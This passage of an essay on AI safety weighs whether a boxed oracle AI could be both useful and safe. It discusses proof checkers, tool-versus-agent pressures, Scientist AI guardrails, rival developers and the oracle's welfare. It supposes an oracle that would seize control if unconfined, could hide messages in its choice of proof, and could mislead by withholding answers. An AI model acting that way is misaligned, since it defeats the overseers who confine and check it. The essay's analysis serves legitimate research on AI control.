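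Even with a well-chosen goal, the oracle would not be safe to release. If it were free and could take over without risk, the difference between 0.95 and 1 would be reason enough to do so. It holds back only because the box makes an attempt risky, so the operators would have to keep it boxed even after years of good advice.

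## Whether a boxed oracle would be useful and stay boxed

Operators would find it hard to keep a system boxed after years of good advice, since every good answer is a reason to let the system do more. They also face a tradeoff between safety and usefulness from the first day. An oracle is safe but useless if nobody acts on its answers. Once people do, the oracle affects the world through their actions, and much of the risk returns. Short lists of permitted answers and random checks reduce that risk, but they also make the oracle less useful.

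The trade-off is much worse for some questions than for others. If the water company's oracle proposes a pumping timetable that uses 5% less electricity, engineers can calculate the pressure in every district, try the timetable for one night and return to the old one in the morning. If it proposes a new coating for lead pipes, any harm may not appear for 20 years, when the coating will already be in every house.

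### Human plans and technical questions

*An AI-in-a-box success model* proposes a strategy built entirely on questions like the one about the timetable. People would write the long-term plan and divide it into steps, then ask the oracle only for technical help that they could test quickly and that required no irreversible action. They would never ask it how to prevent human extinction or how to align an AGI.

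The post illustrates this with a plan that its author calls lame. A team earns $100 billion, finds out what every AGI researcher is doing, and bribes them all to stop. To earn the money, the team asks the oracle for an easily understood algorithm that predicts short-term share prices. The author, who has worked in high-frequency trading, points out that such an algorithm could make 1,000 trades in a day. If 550 of them were profitable, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because the chance of getting at least 550 heads in 1,000 coin tosses is about 1 in 1,000. The team then sets up an intelligence agency with ten times the budget of the US National Security Agency and asks the oracle for unknown software flaws, which the team can test by trying to break into a computer. The author doesn't explain how to make the researchers stop and admits that this may be the hardest part.

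The answers in these examples are easier to test than to undo. If a software flaw leaks, the team can't make it secret again. A test also shows only that an answer works, and a program that trades well may do other things too. Asking for a program people can understand reduces this danger but rules out many of the best programs.

The proposal also conflicts with myopia, because it would reward the oracle only after the team knows that its answer works. Rewarding results would bring back the incentive to plan ahead, as in Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment. If the team instead graded each answer before testing it, the oracle would earn rewards for answers that look good, whether or not they work.

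A reader of the post thought its author was too pessimistic about long-term plans, because an oracle that cares only about its immediate reward might still think carefully about the distant future if a good plan earned a high reward today. This is possible, but only if somebody can recognise today that the plan is good.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no AI output is both checkable by people and powerful enough to save the world. He thinks the first team with a powerful AI has to use it for a "pivotal act", a step large enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. People don't know how to take such a step safely now, so the AI would have to know something about the world that they don't. They therefore couldn't work out all the consequences of what it proposed.

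The best reply is that people can check an answer without foreseeing everything that follows from it. A locksmith who could never guess a safe's combination can test one in seconds. The team in the 2022 post also doesn't need a single answer that saves the world, because people make the plan and the oracle supplies only the parts. One reader of the post suggested using a myopic oracle to speed up alignment research, where the parts might include theorems and software with proven properties.

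This reply shows that a checkable answer can be very valuable, but it doesn't produce a pivotal act, because the post's plan lacks the step that would be one. Parts that are safe separately can also be dangerous together, as with the two halves of a 10-bit answer. Yudkowsky did not prove his sweeping claim, and a single good example would refute it. Until somebody finds one, his objection counts heavily against boxing as a plan for protecting the world. It has little force against using a boxed oracle for a modest purpose, such as helping a water company reduce leaks.

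### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematics offers the best current example of questions that are hard to answer but easy to check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, most of them written by an unreleased internal model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

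Many of the results came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a mathematical argument. Somebody states the theorem in Lean, and a person or an AI then supplies a proof. A small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks one. The user must also check that the proof adds no new axioms and does not contain the keyword "sorry", which marks a gap in the proof.

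If the kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the theorem is true regardless of who wrote the proof or why. A hostile oracle would gain nothing from charm or threats, because the kernel checks only whether each step is valid. The kernel's result also avoids the conflict with myopia, because it can arrive while the room is still sealed, without relying on an operator's opinion or any outside event.

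The guarantee covers only what somebody has written in Lean, which was about 42% of the main results according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the release, but the overall error rate is unknown because mathematicians had hardly begun to read the rest. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that he expected most of the work to be correct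 or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

### What it leaves to people

A formal proof that passes a checker may differ from the written proof it is meant to translate. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that Lean accepted the proof might think the faulty one was sound.

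Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's best-known result, a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. In one estimate, the written proof claims that four extra derivatives are enough, but the matching Lean code uses five and so proves a weaker result. They make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

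Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no general method can translate mathematical prose into Lean faithfully, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than solving the halting problem. Like the theorem about Harm, this limits general methods, and careful people can still translate a particular paper. But they have to do it themselves, and for an oracle the most important part is reading the formal statement, because a mistranslated condition could make the theorem true but useless.

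An oracle could also send its readers a message through its choice of proof, since most theorems have many valid proofs. The kernel would accept the proof with or without the message. Operators could keep the proof inside the machine and release only the verdict, which is one bit, but then nobody would learn why the theorem is true. That loss would be small for some of OpenAI's manuscripts, which are already hard to understand. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it.

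A proof checker's verdict doesn't show which questions the oracle chose to leave unanswered. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Such a list would matter for safety if the oracle were untrusted, because withholding answers is one of the few ways it could mislead people without the checker detecting it.

Few practical questions have provable answers. A water company could ask for a proof that its control software never opens two particular valves at once, but the proof would apply to a formal description of the valves, and a valve that had rusted open would not match it. The company could also ask for a rota that gets 40 crews to 300 jobs without breaking any working-time rule, because a short program can check the rota. But it couldn't get a proof that a main will burst this winter, because that depends on the soil, the weather and the age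 of the pipe, which no set of axioms contains. Nor could it get a proof that it should spend its money on mains rather than on water testing. An oracle limited to provable answers would help mathematicians and programmers a great deal, but would help the company only occasionally.

### Why tools tend to become agents

The less an oracle is allowed to do, the more its owners have to gain by relaxing the rules. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, hoped in 2012 that people could keep even very capable systems as tools. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a critique of the organisation now called MIRI, he gave the example of Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. The user can ask for another route or ignore the suggestions. He thought a much more capable "tool AI" could work the same way, calculating which action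 would best serve a given purpose and showing people the calculation. Unlike an oracle whose goal is a high score, such a tool has no goal that its answers serve.

Gwern argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that agents would outcompete tools. An agent acts without waiting for a person to read and approve its advice. If a water main bursts at 3 a.m., a system that can close the valves saves more water than one that has to wake an engineer. Gwern also argued that agents would be better at finding answers, because they can learn to make the choices involved in thinking and learning, such as which data to examine, which experiment to run and which calculation to continue.

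The point about thinking is less of a problem for a boxed oracle than for Karnofsky's tool, which was supposed to be safe because it pursued no goals. A boxed oracle can be as much of an agent as its makers want, as long as it stays inside the box. BoMAI, for example, plans and chooses its outputs to earn reward, and its safety comes from the door and the short episode. The point about speed applies to both designs, because a person must read every answer before anything happens. A company with no rivals can accept that delay. If another project might finish first, the company's managers have a reason to skip precautions, a danger that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom raised in their 2012 paper.

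Anthropic described this pressure in *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026). The company says that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. That level of access is now routine, and Anthropic says its developers are more productive as a result.

Anthropic divides the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as models gain ability and access. If the yearly chance of a serious failure fell from one in 100 to one in 1,000 while the damage rose from $1 million to $100 million, the expected loss would rise from $10,000 to $100,000 a year. The company's staff would see fewer failures and could easily conclude that they were safer.

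Anthropic weighs this against the growing disadvantages of not using the systems, and concludes that wider use is better on balance, provided that developers can limit the damage. It sells these products, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But that interest doesn't always decide what it releases, since it judged the possible damage from one model, Claude Mythos Preview, too great for a release in April 2026. It expects releases of similarly capable models to become appropriate later, as other organisations strengthen their defences.

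Developers sometimes loosen confinement for ordinary reasons such as reliability. Anthropic first ran the whole of Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work, inside a virtual machine. If the virtual machine failed to start, the assistant stopped working, so Anthropic moved the part that plans and talks to the user outside and kept the code that the assistant runs inside the virtual machine. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, and that may be right, but an oracle's operators would face many requests to loosen its confinement for similar reasons.

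People's attention also weakens with repetition. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, approved about 93% of its permission requests, and they paid less attention to each request as the number grew. An oracle's gatekeepers would have a similar job. If one answer in 10,000 is bad, a gatekeeper who reads 20 each working day will see a bad one about once every two years.

This evidence shows that a careful company can change its mind within a year about what access is acceptable, without any disaster or deception prompting the change. But all of it comes from agents that companies built to act, so it doesn't show that a laboratory would open a box it had built for an oracle.

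### A question-answerer without goals

Bengio and colleagues think that a system without goals can still compete, and their Scientist AI is the most developed current attempt to design one. Its world model generates theories that could explain the available data and assigns each a probability. A second component answers questions by combining the theories' predictions. Suppose one theory of pipe corrosion has a probability of 70% and gives a water main a 90% chance of bursting, while a rival theory has a probability of 30% and gives it a 20% chance. The combined estimate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, or 69%. Ignoring the rival theory would raise the estimate to 90%, and the design is supposed to prevent that kind of overconfidence.

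The system gets no reward for the main bursting or holding, so its makers hope it will have no reason to influence which happens. They also intend it to treat human writing as evidence of what people say, which may differ from what is true. That should make it less likely to copy the goals and deceptions in its training data.

The proposal can answer Gwern's argument because companies could keep their agents and use the Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before an agent acted, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm and block it if that probability was too high. This would slow the agent a little, but no person would have to read every step. The guardrail's estimates would need to be accurate even for actions that an agent had chosen because they looked harmless, which is much harder than forecasting leaks.

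The lack of agency is also easy to undo. Anyone can ask a question-answerer which action would best achieve a goal, take that action, report the result and ask again. A short program can do this thousands of times an hour, and the program and the question-answerer together are an agent. A Scientist AI would therefore still need something like a box, mainly to control what people do with it. The 2025 paper sets out a research plan and reports no large working system. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, that year to pursue the plan, but no one has yet shown that such a system could match the agents companies already sell.

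### Developers who build no box

Even a perfect box around one system does not make a rival's system safe. The 2022 post raises the problem that another team might build an unsafe AGI a little later. Its author hopes an oracle could make its owners rich and well informed enough to delay other projects for a decade or more. This depends on the missing last step of the plan, and a private intelligence agency that watches every AI researcher would itself be dangerous.

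A lead over rivals is also short compared with the time careful checking takes. A team that is six months ahead and needs two weeks to test each answer can use about 13 answers, one after another, before the rival catches up. Several boxed oracles at once would not be safe for long either. If five companies each have one, and each box has an independent 2% chance of failing in any year, the chance that at least one fails within ten years is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

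The objection is sound, but it applies to every precaution that a single developer can take. A company that built a well-meaning AI would face the same rivals. Developers therefore need common rules, and a rule requiring confinement is easier to check than one about an AI's goals. An inspector can trace the cables of a rival's machine and read the records of who asked it what, but nobody knows how to inspect its goals reliably. Governments that distrust each other could therefore agree more easily on a confinement rule, although a rival that hid its machine would escape either kind.

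### The interests of the system in the box

Some people object that boxing an oracle could harm the oracle itself. If an oracle can suffer, its keepers may be imprisoning someone who has done nothing wrong, and resetting it after each answer may be worse than imprisonment. Nobody has a reliable test for whether an AI system can suffer, so a lack of proof that it can is not enough reason to dismiss the objection.

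One reply is that confinement hurts people because it frustrates their desires, such as those for company, movement and a future. A truly myopic oracle would want nothing beyond the current episode, so being confined and reset might not frustrate any of its desires. This reply fails if training has gone wrong and produced a system with hidden long-term goals. Such a system would have the most to lose from confinement and would also be the most dangerous to release. There is also something uncomfortable about making a mind that could suffer and shaping it to be content with confinement.

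A better reply compares the box with quarantine. Doctors may confine a traveller who carries a dangerous infection through no fault of her own, because the risk to others is great enough, but they owe her comfortable conditions and release as soon as it is safe. On this view, the possibility that an oracle could suffer is a strong reason to hesitate before building one, but only a weak reason to free one whose goals nobody understands. The keepers would also have to take simple precautions in case people later learn that such systems have interests. For example, they could look for signs of distress and store old copies instead of deleting them, though each stored copy would also have to be confined.
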